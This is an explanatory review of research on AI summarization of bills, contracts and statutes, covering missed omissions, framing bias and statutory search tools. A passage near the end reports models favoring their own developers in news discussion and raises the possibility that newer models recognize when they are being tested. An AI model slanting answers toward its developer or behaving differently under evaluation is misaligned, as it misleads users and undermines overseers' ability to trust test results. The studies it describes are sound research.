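The standard material for bills is still the collection that Kornilova and Eidelman published in 2019. It has 33,422 bills from Congress, each with a summary by the Congressional Research Service, and a smaller set of California bills with summaries by the legislature's lawyers.

Kornilova and Eidelman kept only bills of 5,000 to 20,000 characters, about 28% of the total. Most of the bills they dropped were too short to need a summary, but the upper limit, perhaps 15 printed pages, also excluded every omnibus bill. They explained that very long bills consist of several large sections, which makes them harder to summarize, and left them to future work. They also noticed that most of the human summaries were between 1,000 and 2,000 characters long, whatever the length of the bill. The summary of a longer bill therefore had more clauses to cover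 in about the same space.

At the time, a program called ROUGE graded machine summaries by counting the words, or pairs of neighboring words, that they shared with the official ones. The tested programs copied whole sentences out of the bill. The best scored about 41 out of 100 on single words, and a program that had access to the official summary and picked sentences to match it would have scored only 48.

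The same word counts also determined what the programs learned. The training data marked a sentence as worth including if more than a tenth of its word pairs appeared in the official summary, so a program trained on it learns to skip the kinds of sentences that official summarizers skip.

By 2026 models did much of the grading, as in the *Thomson* test suite, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates each summary against the official one. Models are better graders than word counts because they recognize paraphrases. Scores are high and close together on the group of legal summarization tests that includes the bills. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.8, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.3, GLM 5.2 scored 90.0, and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, scored 89.4.

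When a small model beats one of the strongest, the test probably no longer distinguishes well between models. The high scores also don't conflict with the low recall on court files, because the documents and the scoring differ. The bills are at most about 5,000 tokens long, and even the shortest case files are six times longer. The judge gives an overall rating, while Dou and colleagues count particular facts.

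A more basic problem is that the judge rates completeness, one of its five criteria, only against the reference summary. Suppose the reference for the Legislative Branch act had been the summary by the Senate committee's majority, which left out Section 213. A model that also left out the section would lose no marks for doing so, while a model that reported the $500,000 payments would gain none for completeness and might lose some for conciseness. The first model would then appear at least as thorough as the second.

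Dou and colleagues' method has the same weakness, since it penalizes a model for including any checklist fact that the expert left out. The method is sound only if the references are good, and in medicine they turned out to be poor. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes by clinicians, drawn from two public collections, against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Official summaries of bills may well be better, but Kornilova and Eidelman took them as given.

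### Whether a second model notices the gap

A tester could skip the reference and have a second model compare the summary directly with the source. But missing information "leaves no output span to inspect" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*), so the checker has to work out what should have been there.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests models with 1,414 yes-or-no questions built on Korean court decisions. In the summarization questions, a model is given a decision and a summary of it and judges whether the summary is right. Some of the false summaries contain invented material, and others leave out something legally essential. Across all tasks, omission was the hardest of eight types of error, with an average score of 0.450 out of 1 for the 13 models. GPT-5.4, the strongest model overall, scored 0.933 on hallucination and 0.533 on omission.

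On the summaries with omissions, the models were right 60.0% of the time on average. A program that always gave the more common answer would have been right 58.2% of the time. On the summaries with invented content, the models averaged 86.3%.

In one case, South Korea's Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because the person who signed it lacked the capacity to decide. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, accepted a summary of the ruling that gave the correct outcome but left out the evidence about the person's capacity and the court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view.

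These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the summaries with omissions come from only 11 source items and the models had to answer within 64 tokens, which left little room to reason. Several of the weaker models answered yes to nearly everything, but GPT-5.4 answered yes only about half the time, so its low score on omissions needs another explanation. The wording of the questions might be part of it. The sample questions in the paper ask whether a summary is accurate, and a model that accepts an accurate but incomplete summary has arguably given the right answer. People who check a summary of a bill by asking a model "is this accurate?" have the same problem, because the question doesn't ask what is missing.

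In a cleaner test, Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes, with a single error in one note of each pair, and counted how often a model judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give 0.50. The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Doctors don't seem to have this weakness. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, they caught planted omissions about as often as they caught factual errors.

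Medical notes are very different from appropriations bills, but the pattern matches the Korean one, and it also appears in simpler material. Fox and colleagues describe an earlier test called AbsenceBench, in which models received an original text and an edited copy. The models were good at spotting insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. Ordinary comparison software will find every word deleted between two drafts of a bill, so that task doesn't require a language model.

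### Longer windows and more specific prompts

A context window large enough for the whole bill prevents omissions caused by leaving a clause out of the model's input, but the model may still not use a clause it was given. The losses of 14 to 18 points on court files came from models whose context windows could hold the entire file. *CorpusQA* (2026), a test of questions that require analysis across a whole collection of documents, has similar results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 on collections of 128,000 tokens and 50.7 on collections of a million, and it held up better than the other models tested at that size.

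Even a model that remembered the whole text perfectly would have to leave most of it out, because a summary has to be short. *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (2026) reports that its baseline model compressed meeting transcripts of more than 10,000 tokens to under 1% of their length. The human-written reference summaries in the same collection were just as brief, at 0.62%. At that rate, a summary of the budget bill would be about 1,400 words long, and the AI ban's proportional share would be three words.

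Better prompts are more promising. The models that summarized the court files left out about half of the facts even though their instructions defined all 26 checklist items, so describing what the summary should cover isn't enough. Changing the procedure helped much more. Dou and colleagues cut the files into pieces of 16,000 tokens and had a model go through them in order, once for each item, updating its answer as it went. Recall was an average of 28.2 points higher than in the summaries by the top five models. The gain was 36.6 points for settlements and 45.9 for related cases, the items that the summaries had missed most.

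This method also produced a good deal of wrong material. Early mistakes tended to stay in the answer as the model moved on, and its best overall score was 38.8, compared with 46.9 for GPT-4.1 reading the whole file at once. Dou and colleagues also tried an agent, a model that uses software tools to search and skim the documents much as a lawyer would. It used fewer tokens than either method and had higher precision, but lower recall. The thorough but error-prone method is the better choice for someone worried about a hidden clause, because she can dismiss a false alarm after reading the page it points to.

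The medical study had similar results. Rewording the judge's instructions, having it vote several times and tuning the prompt automatically all failed to make it reliable at spotting omissions in a single note. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped. But the version that caught the most flawed notes found only 36.9% of them, and it raised a false alarm on 6.2% of the sound ones.

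Both improvements depend on turning an open request into a list of specific things to look for. Such a list exists for lawsuits, because lawyers know that cases have filing dates, rulings and sometimes settlements, but an omnibus bill can contain anything. A model can list everything in a 1,000-page bill, but somebody would then have to read a very long list. To shorten it, the reader has to say which kinds of provision concern her, and she can name only the kinds she has already thought of.

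## Can a summary mislead by its wording and emphasis?

A summary can be free of false statements and still settle the reader's opinion of a clause. Suppose section 52 of the imaginary Care Homes Act reads:

> (a) An inspector may enter a care home at any time without notice and may copy any record kept there.
> (b) An inspector may not copy a resident's medical record without the resident's consent, unless the inspector reasonably believes that a resident is at risk of harm.

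All three of these summaries are accurate:

- "Inspectors can make surprise visits to care homes but generally need a resident's consent to copy medical records."
- "Inspectors can enter care homes at any hour and, in some cases, copy residents' medical records without their consent."
- "The section sets out inspectors' powers of entry and their access to records."

The first summary would reassure a man who worries about neglect at his mother's care home. The second might turn him against the bill, and after reading the third he would probably move on to section 53. "Surprise visits" and "enter at any hour" describe the same power in different words, which *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls equivalence framing. Choosing between the consent rule and its exception is emphasis framing, which makes one part of the content more prominent than another. The third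 summary would suit a drafter who wanted the clause to go unnoticed, and it is the hardest to call biased because it takes no side.

### Experiments on news and product reviews

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that, averaged across the models they tested, summaries changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases and relied too heavily on its early part in 10.12%.

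An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), explains the method. The sources were 1,000 broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and any mismatch counted as a change of framing. To measure reliance on early text, the researchers split each source into thirds and scored how close in meaning the summary was to each third. A summary counted as biased if its score for the first third was at least 0.05 higher than its score for the middle third.

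A mismatch in labels doesn't always mean that the summary misled anyone. In the earlier version, reversals between positive and negative never exceeded 4% of a model's summaries, and nearly all the other changes were to or from neutral. One reviewer praised a tablet, complained about its storage and said he was sending it back. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentioned the good points, the complaints and the return. Many shoppers would find that fair, but it counted as a change because the label went from neutral to negative.

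In the human study, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries that the researchers had picked because the framing had changed sharply, such as from negative to positive. Readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading the summaries and 52% after reading the original reviews. The university reports this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points. This result indicates how much a strongly tilted summary can sway people, not how much a typical one does. The models were also old or small, with GPT-3.5-turbo and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 among the largest.

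None of the material was legal, and the sentiment measure would work badly on law because most statutes would score as neutral whatever their effect, whereas a product review expresses an opinion that a summary can distort. The third summary of section 52 would probably score as perfectly consistent with its source.

A study of historical summaries is closer to the legal case, because neither of the texts it compares was written to persuade. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) studied accounts of two twentieth-century events, including the Seattle general strike of 1919. Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe* reports that about 1,900 people took part and that GPT-4o's default summaries moved readers towards more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's entries did. Karell,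 the senior author, said in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that this happened even when the information was accurate, and that the effects were modest but might add up for frequent users.

### Do models add slant or remove it?

Pastorino and Moosavi's benchmark *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025, updated 2026) covers 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Each summary was a single sentence, so the system had to choose one thing to put first. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each sentence was framed, meaning that it pushed an interpretation of the event. Human experts then labeled 320 of the sentences, and the researchers used the disagreements to adjust the framing rates. The experts judged that 16.3% of the sentences the models had labeled unframed were framed.

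The larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, often framed stories more than the BBC's own summaries did. The gap was clearest in political news, where about 53% of the human-written summaries were framed and nearly all of the stronger models exceeded that rate. Human-written summaries are therefore not a neutral standard for political texts. The benchmark records whether a summary is framed, but not which way it leans.

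Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, found nearly the opposite in everyday products. They used the summarizers in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser to collect 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles. About 30% of the slanted articles received a less slanted summary, and 94.7% of the neutral articles received a neutral one.

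Both findings can be true, since Pastorino and Moosavi compared models with human summarizers, while Xia and colleagues compared each summary with its source. A summary can be milder than the article and still steer readers toward an interpretation.

The softening was also uneven. Summaries toned down 41.2% of articles that favored Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. Edge neutralized 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that partisan articles may express praise and hostility differently, which would make some stances easier to lose in a summary. Whatever the cause, a reader who sees only the summaries gets a different balance of opinion from the one in the press.

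The summaries reduced the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed any, which may be a drawback for someone looking for hidden provisions. People often learn about a buried clause because someone protests it, as the attorneys general did when they wrote to Congress against the ban on state AI laws. A calm summary of an angry letter could keep every fact and still give a legislator no reason to open the bill.

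### Whose objections reach the summary of a debate

Legislators also find provisions by listening to one another. Brendan Boyle warned about the AI ban during the House debate, and a summary of that debate would be useful only if it kept his warning. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches.

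Standard scoring methods are poor at detecting whether a summary attributes positions to the right speakers. In a toy debate about spending on doughnuts, a summary that swapped two speakers' positions scored 0.72 on a common measure of similarity, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62. So Cunningham and colleagues had a separate model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then compared the reconstructions with the original speech. Three human annotators checked a sample of these reconstructions and rated 96% accurate.

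Speaking order had the largest effect on how well the summaries represented each speaker. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best, while two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favored the end of the debate and left out many speakers in the middle entirely. GPT-5 showed little of this bias.

Speakers of less widely used languages also fared worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations may have lost some content, since the Parliament often translates through an intermediate language. The scoring is also less reliable for these languages.

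The speaker's party had a smaller effect. The Claude models covered speeches from left-of-centre parties more completely than those from other parties, but with similar accuracy.

Adding an instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not reduce the order bias. A different procedure greatly reduced it, but not the effects of language or party. The model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings for the issue, position, arguments and proposals, then combined the speeches one heading at a time before writing the final summary. In Phi-4, the preference for left-of-centre parties became visible only when the model left out fewer speakers under the new procedure.

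### The drafter's own words

A summary can take its slant from the bill. Many bills open with a short title, findings and a statement of purpose, all written by people who want the bill to pass. Suppose the sponsors of section 52 call their bill the Safe and Dignified Care Act and state its purpose as "to protect vulnerable residents". A model might then write, "The Safe and Dignified Care Act protects vulnerable residents by allowing unannounced inspections." This repeats the bill's language but presents the sponsors' prediction as a fact about what the law will do. Writing "aims to protect" would correct the claim but keep the sponsors' emphasis.

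Models may repeat this material for at least two reasons. It comes first, and the results on early text suggest that models sometimes give the beginning too much attention. It is also written in ordinary prose, while the clauses that change the law may consist of cross-references and editing instructions. Headings inside the bill can be misleading too. A model that relied on them would have reported the AI ban as part of a "modernization initiative".

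Official explanations may also favor one side. Swiss voters receive a government booklet before each national vote, and its descriptions should be balanced. *Voting Booklet Bias* (2023) ran a program that detects whether a statement is for or against a proposal on the text of such a booklet. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is balanced and higher scores favor the proposal, the median statement about each of two pension reforms scored above 0.9. Only the text on a factory farming initiative scored near 0.5. The program may have mistaken some descriptions of a reform's aims for support, but a model summarizing the booklet could make the same mistake.

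Readers can test whether a summary has picked up the drafter's framing by removing the title, findings and purpose clause from the text, asking the model for a second summary, and comparing the two. Any praise that appears only in the first summary came from the drafter. The removed parts are still worth reading, because a statement of purpose can affect how courts interpret the rest.

### What the prompt and the operator can do

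The wording of a reader's question can also slant the answer. "How does section 52 protect residents?" invites the first of the three summaries, and "What can inspectors do without consent?" the second. Both questions deserve a truthful answer, but someone who asks only one learns only half of what the clause says.

The tool's operator has more influence, because they can write standing instructions that the user normally never sees. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such steering works. Nine models summarized 1,000 news articles in about 100 tokens each, under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then judged which way each summary leaned.

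| Model | Judged left when told to lean left | Judged right when told to lean right |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |

Most of the failed summaries were rated centrist rather than slanted the opposite way. Gemini 3 Pro judged its own summaries along with the other models'. It rated only political lean, so the figures don't measure whether the slanted summaries stayed accurate. Still, an operator needs only a prompt with a few examples to get partisan summaries from several leading models.

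*Left, Right, or Center?* tested overt instructions, but operators can be less direct. An agency might tell its chatbot to "explain how the new law helps families", which sounds like ordinary public communication. The chatbot's summaries could then focus on the law's benefits and ignore its drawbacks, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists as a form of covert political bias. Unless the agency publishes its instructions, a citizen cannot tell whether the model or the agency chose that emphasis.

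### Partisan slant and the developer's interests

None of the experiments above measured slant in model summaries of bills, ballot measures or contracts, and no such test seems to exist for bills or ballot measures. The closest is *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), which gave nine models the official texts for 48 Swiss national votes and asked them to vote yes or no.

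A model's score on a political questionnaire probably doesn't predict how it will describe a bill, since it did not predict how the model voted on ballot measures. On a standard questionnaire, 66 models all scored to the left of the average member of the Swiss parliament. On the actual ballot measures, most of the eight models that gave usable answers agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. Two of the eight voted no on more than 80% of the measures, whichever side had proposed them.

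Barmettler also varied how much of the official text the models received. Adding the arguments for and against rarely changed a vote, and each model gave the same answer across the versions 81% to 96% of the time. This might mean that the framing in an official text has little effect on models. But they may have memorized some of the results from their training data, and a model could keep the same vote while writing a very different summary.

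Bills about AI raise a further problem, because the companies that build the models have a stake in those bills. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 kinds of question. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favorable when the story concerned their own developer. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.148, and was 0.036 for OpenAI, on a scale where 1 would mean always defending the developer and always condemning its rivals. They found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

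Finke and Casper asked models whether a story gave a reason to regulate the company more. One story reported that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data. DeepSeek's newest model in the test said no, and pointed out that OpenAI was being sued over its own use of data. Finke and Casper chose this answer as an extreme example, but even it is defensible on its own. The bias is visible only when many answers about different companies are compared.

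For all four companies with a significant effect, the newest model was the least partial. Finke and Casper say this could be progress, chance, or a sign that newer models recognize when they are being tested.

Developers may not have intended any of this. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company matched the identity the researchers gave them. A model told it was "Kingo" strongly preferred Ramp AI, its fictional developer. If the preference follows the name, an operator could change it by editing one line of the instructions.

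Criticism of a company is different from a bill that regulates it, so these studies don't show that a model would describe the ban on state AI laws too kindly. Researchers could test that by asking models to describe both the AI ban and an otherwise identical ban on state rules for another industry, such as insurance, and comparing the descriptions.

### Which remedies worked

Alessa and colleagues found little benefit from a prompt that warned models against changing the sentiment or leaving parts out. For one Llama model, the prompt reduced changes of framing from 21.9% to 21.0% on the news interviews but raised them from 14.5% to 15.2% on the product reviews, where over-reliance on early text also rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. None of the 18 remedies they tested worked for every model and every problem.

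The most effective remedy tested for framing in the reviews made negative words less likely, but it lowered the framing rate only to 13.6%. It would be the wrong fix for summaries of bills even if it worked better, because a warning about a harmful clause needs negative words.

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 open models on summarizing groups of left, right and centrist news articles. The effect of prompting for fairness varied by model. No remedy they tried, including having a large model pick the fairest of several summaries, reliably preserved the articles' sentiment toward the people and organizations they named.

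Training helped more. Pastorino and Moosavi found that models framed stories less often after training on the BBC's summaries. To copy this approach, a newsroom or legislature would need a large set of summaries it trusted, and its models would learn any slant in them.

For politically sensitive work, Finke and Casper suggest that readers who can't retrain a model use models from more than one company, or no model at all. Using several companies' models should help when a model favors its developer. It offers less protection against a slant that the models share, and the 66 models given Barmettler's questionnaire answered it very similarly.

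Because models can be steered, readers could also ask for the strongest accurate summaries that a supporter and an opponent would each write. None of these studies tried this as a safeguard, and weaker models might give two centrist answers. But for section 52 it should produce something like the first two summaries, and the contradiction between them would prompt the reader to check subsection (b).

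## Can a model find a provision when it is told what to look for?

A model writing a summary has to decide what matters, but in a directed search it only has to judge whether each passage fits the reader's description. Models are fairly good at that judgment. When a directed search fails, a common reason is that the tool never gave the model the right passage.

The difficulty is greatest in a statutory survey, which has to cover a whole body of law. In 1982 the US Justice Department set out to count the federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could only guess that there were about 3,000. The United States Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject, has about 33 million words, and many crimes are outside the part on criminal law.

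### Splitting a legal code and putting the context back

*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a Stanford University system for finding specified kinds of provisions in a legal code. It first splits the code into its smallest numbered units, which can be deeply nested; one immigration section has eight levels of subsections. It then joins small neighboring units and divides long ones to get pieces of about 1,000 words. In trials, pieces under 100 words often made too little sense on their own, and the model read pieces over 2,000 words unreliably.

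Splitting a law into pieces can separate a rule from the definitions it depends on. Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines a list of terms "for purposes of this Chapter 41". A program that read the chapter piece by piece would give those terms their everyday meaning in the other sections, and so might wrongly accept or reject a provision. STARA extracts each definition from section 41.4, determines that it applies to the whole chapter, and attaches it to each piece of the chapter that uses the term.

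Each piece also gets its headings, its lead-in (the opening words that a numbered list completes), and any text after it that changes its meaning. For example, one item in a federal statute on foreign investment, read alone, is a fragment about cost savings from moving agencies into "the Corporation". A general-purpose retrieval system, which fetches passages that resemble the query, returned the item with its neighbors. STARA added the lead-in, which orders the President to send Congress a reorganization plan within 120 days, and the definition of the Corporation as the US International Development Finance Corporation. A reader looking for reports owed to Congress needs the lead-in to tell that the fragment describes part of one.

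The search begins when the user describes the provisions she wants, with examples if she has them. A model expands her description into detailed criteria. Next, a keyword filter selects the pieces that contain certain words or patterns, usually several thousand. The user can widen the filter or make it match everything, but the search then takes longer and costs more. Finally, a model compares each selected piece with the criteria, labels it relevant or not, gives its reasons and extracts details such as the penalty for a crime. For this step, Surani and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that was already modest by 2025 standards.

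STARA was built to search codes, in which officials have already merged each amendment into the older law. Searching the 2026 appropriations act the same way would have required someone to first merge Section 213 into the 2005 statute it amends.

### Counting federal crimes without a complete list

STARA found 1,983 sections of the code that create crimes. Surani and colleagues gave the same task to two general research agents, which browse the web and write reports, and to a survey tool from the legal database Westlaw. They ran each of these systems three times and kept the run with the highest recall.

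| System | Recall | Precision | Sections listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 0.998 | 0.98 | 1,983 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.144 | 0.89 | 282 |
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 0.072 | 0.415 | 113 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.044 | 0.881 | 84 |

According to the paper's text, STARA found 17 times as many sections as the best rival, but the table gives seven times, the figure Surani and colleagues use on the project's web page. Westlaw's tool also cited 121 provisions that do not exist. The two research agents are more worrying in one respect, because nearly nine in ten of their entries were right. Someone who checked each entry would have been reassured, with no sign that at least 85% of the known crimes were missing.

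Nobody has a complete list of federal crimes, so Surani and colleagues could not calculate STARA's recall directly. They used the best partial list, which researchers at the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center compiled in 2019 by searching the code for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". They removed sections that Congress had since repealed or moved, and counted how many of the rest STARA had flagged. They then read each section it had not flagged and dropped it from the list if it did not belong. This review could only raise the measured recall, because nobody rechecked the listed sections that STARA had flagged.

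The method assumes that STARA's misses are unrelated to the gaps in the list. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because STARA and the list both depend on keywords. If 100 sections created crimes in unusual words that matched neither the 2019 search phrases nor STARA's filter, the list and STARA would both miss them, and the measured recall would still be 0.998. STARA did reproduce almost all of the best human list, and it added 514 sections.

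Precision was simpler to measure. The team checked 50 randomly chosen STARA results and found 49 correct. With a sample that small, the true precision could be nearer 90%.

The team also tested the system with parts removed to see what the added context contributes. Given the bare text and basic instructions, the model had a recall of 0.990 but a precision of only 0.58. Better instructions raised precision to 0.76, and adding lead-ins and following text raised it to 0.96. Context therefore mainly helped the model distinguish crimes from civil fines and disciplinary measures, which look similar in isolation. Context also raised the share of crimes for which the model correctly reported the conduct, the seriousness and the penalty from 32% to 76%. Even the full system got about a quarter of those descriptions wrong or incomplete, so readers can use its results to find the relevant sections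 but still need to read them.

The results on two other tasks were similar. In a search for sections that require agencies to report to Congress, STARA found 99.5% of the 1,449 on an official list and 5,365 others, with a precision of 0.96. In a search of San Francisco's laws, it found all 111 known city commissions and 33 others. That search covered all the city's codes and 15,833 resolutions, took 20 minutes and cost $0.86 in computing. Two city employees who spent about two hours on just one of the codes found 21 and 30 of its 35 known commissions. San Francisco has since used STARA to cut reporting duties.

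### Unemployment law in fifty states

LaborBench is a harder test, which Hariri and Ho (2025) built from tables the US Department of Labor publishes to compare the states' unemployment insurance laws. They report in *AI for Statutory Simplification* that about half a dozen lawyers spend roughly six months on the comparison, which fills 200 pages. One question in the test is whether a claimant in a given state can choose to have state income tax withheld from benefits.

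The best system in the original test, a language model given passages from a search, got about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions right. Some of its mistakes were plain misreadings. Colorado and the federal government both count someone as an employer once they have used a worker on 20 days, each in a different week, but Google's Gemini reported the federal threshold as 20 weeks.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested STARA and the commercial survey tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, had also worked on STARA.

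| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Best earlier retrieval system | 66% | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| STARA | 83% | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| STARA, after correcting the answers | 92% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The last row is included because the Labor Department's tables were incomplete. STARA answered yes 181 times where the tables indicated no. Afane and colleagues read the statutes behind all 181 answers and found that in 135 cases the state did have the provision and the government's lawyers had missed it.

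The largest group of missed provisions concerned excusing people from repaying excess benefits. For California, the tables listed financial hardship as the only ground. The statute also excuses people who were overpaid through no fault of their own, if taking the money back would be against "equity and good conscience", and it has another ground for overpayments that an employer induced. A claimant who relied on the table might have repaid money she could have kept. Michigan had the most gaps, nine in 31 questions.

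Afane and colleagues suggest that the lawyers missed these provisions because states use different terms for the same idea, put important language in definitions and cross-references, and phrase things in ways that a keyword search wouldn't catch. A drafter could do several of these things on purpose to hide a provision.

The corrected score of 92% is credible, but it isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers did not recheck all of those tools' answers against the statutes. They did check every apparent false alarm on three sample questions, and found that seven of STARA's nine were real provisions, as were three of Lexis+ AI's eight and five of Westlaw AI's 47. A full correction would give the commercial tools credit for such finds, but would also count against them any provisions that both they and the Labor Department had missed. Nobody rechecked the questions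 on which STARA and the Labor Department agreed that a state had no such law, so both may have missed some provisions.

Of the 46 remaining false alarms, two cited the wrong state's law and 44 were errors of reasoning. In one of the 44, STARA treated a Michigan law that lets agencies share information about food stamps as permission to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Many of the others involved rules that had expired but were still printed in the code. For example, Michigan's code still includes a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, and the question did not specify whether old rules counted. These errors came partly from the question's wording, so anyone running a directed search should specify the relevant date.

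### Why STARA missed 69 provisions

The 69 misses are harder to investigate than the false alarms, because they come with no citation. Two questions accounted for 24 of the misses. One asked whether a person can receive benefits while looking only for part-time work, and the other asked whether a state covers more nonprofit employers than federal law requires.

States express both rules in many different ways, and Afane and colleagues think that the keyword filter often discarded the relevant text before any model read it. To save computing, they had sorted the 40 kinds of question into eight batches of five and used one filter for each batch. (Their counts don't fit together perfectly. With 181 false alarms and 69 misses, accuracy would be 85%, a little above the published 83%.)

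STARA missed other rules because they were in texts it had not searched. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule about part-time work is in regulations or agency policy, which the Labor Department's lawyers had consulted.

STARA's recall was 0.998 on federal crimes and 0.87 here, probably partly because Congress tends to use stock phrases when it creates crimes, whereas the fifty state legislatures have no common phrase for part-time job seekers. The way the researchers measured recall may explain some of the rest, since a list compiled by keyword search is a weak test of what another keyword filter misses. Turning the filter off avoids these misses, but reading everything is slow. Even with filters, one question across fifty states took about 3.3 hours when STARA ran one task at a time.

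### Commercial survey tools

Westlaw and LexisNexis advertise surveys of all fifty states in minutes, but their tools failed in opposite directions. Westlaw AI answered yes so often that it would have done about as well by always answering yes. For instance, it classified 41 states as defining "employer" differently from federal law, though many of them copy the federal definition. A limit of 300 characters per query may have hurt its performance, because the researchers had to cut most of the background from their questions.

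Lexis+ AI accepted the full questions but found only 29% of the provisions, so a user who asked which states have a certain law would have received a short list missing most of the right answers.

The Lexis tool also gave different answers depending on how the user ran the search. It can survey every state at once or search up to three states that the user selects. Afane and colleagues asked 24 questions in both modes, and 12 of the answers changed, including seven of the eight about whether states exclude National Guard members from unemployment insurance. Accuracy was 66% in the full survey and 83% in the narrower mode.

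### Clauses in contracts

A single contract usually fits in a model's context window, so the model can read the whole text without a filter. Much of the research uses CUAD, a collection of 510 commercial contracts in which lawyers marked 41 kinds of clauses, such as exclusivity and governing law. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) gave four models the full contracts and asked for all 41 kinds.

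Gemini 3 Flash missed the fewest clauses, 4.5% of those present, but it reported 19.1% of the absent ones as present. Llama 3.3 70B missed 18.0% and wrongly reported 7.7%. GPT-5.2 was near 12% on both. Gemini's mix of errors is better for someone worried about a hidden clause.

Finding a clause was easier than reporting it correctly. Another model compared each clause the four models had found with the text the lawyers had marked, and judged 51% to 57% of them wrong. Under its strict standard, a lost exception or a "may" in place of "shall" was an error. The error rate was 65% to 74% for obligations and amounts, and 29% to 35% for dates and time limits. Most errors concerned a clause's scope, and some of those may only mean that a model quoted more or less text than the lawyers had marked.

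In a second experiment, Yadav and Gurugubelli had a small open model debate each finding in several roles, including one that challenged the finding and one that defended it using only quotations from the contract. This reduced the number of clauses the model invented by 45% in a sample of 120 contracts.

*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the legal software company Onit compared five leading models with a small model of its own. The models looked for 26 items in each of 24 contracts. The five leading models had a recall of 0.86 to 0.90 and a precision of 0.69 to 0.78, while Onit's model had similar recall and higher precision, 0.81. True precision was probably higher for all the models, because the scoring was rigid and could count a correct date as wrong if it was in a different format. But Onit drew the contracts from a pool in which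 an automatic search had already found at least 22 of the 26 items. The test therefore excluded contracts with drafting odd enough to defeat that search, which are the ones that matter most for buried provisions.

People often read a contract to answer a specific question, such as whether they may keep copies of confidential information. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, had ten models check the same 17 statements against each of 123 confidentiality agreements and label each statement as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The models were right 74% to 83% of the time. GPT-6 Astra cost about 68 times as much per contract as Gemini 3.5 Flash and scored slightly lower.

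The answers also depended on incidental features of the request. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer about a particular statement last instead of first, 14 of 90 answers changed, 12 of them for the worse.

Asking the models the same question again exposed few of their errors. Claude Sonnet 5 answered each of 93 questions 12 times, under four versions of the request. It gave the same answer every time on 76 of them, and six of those answers were wrong. Taking the majority of three answers raised or lowered accuracy by about a point at most for the four models in this part of the study. Jev, a system that picks from fixed options, was the most consistent of the four but also had the most repeated errors, with 17. In 13 of those, the contract did not address the issue, but Jev kept assigning it a position.

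### Agents that don't read everything

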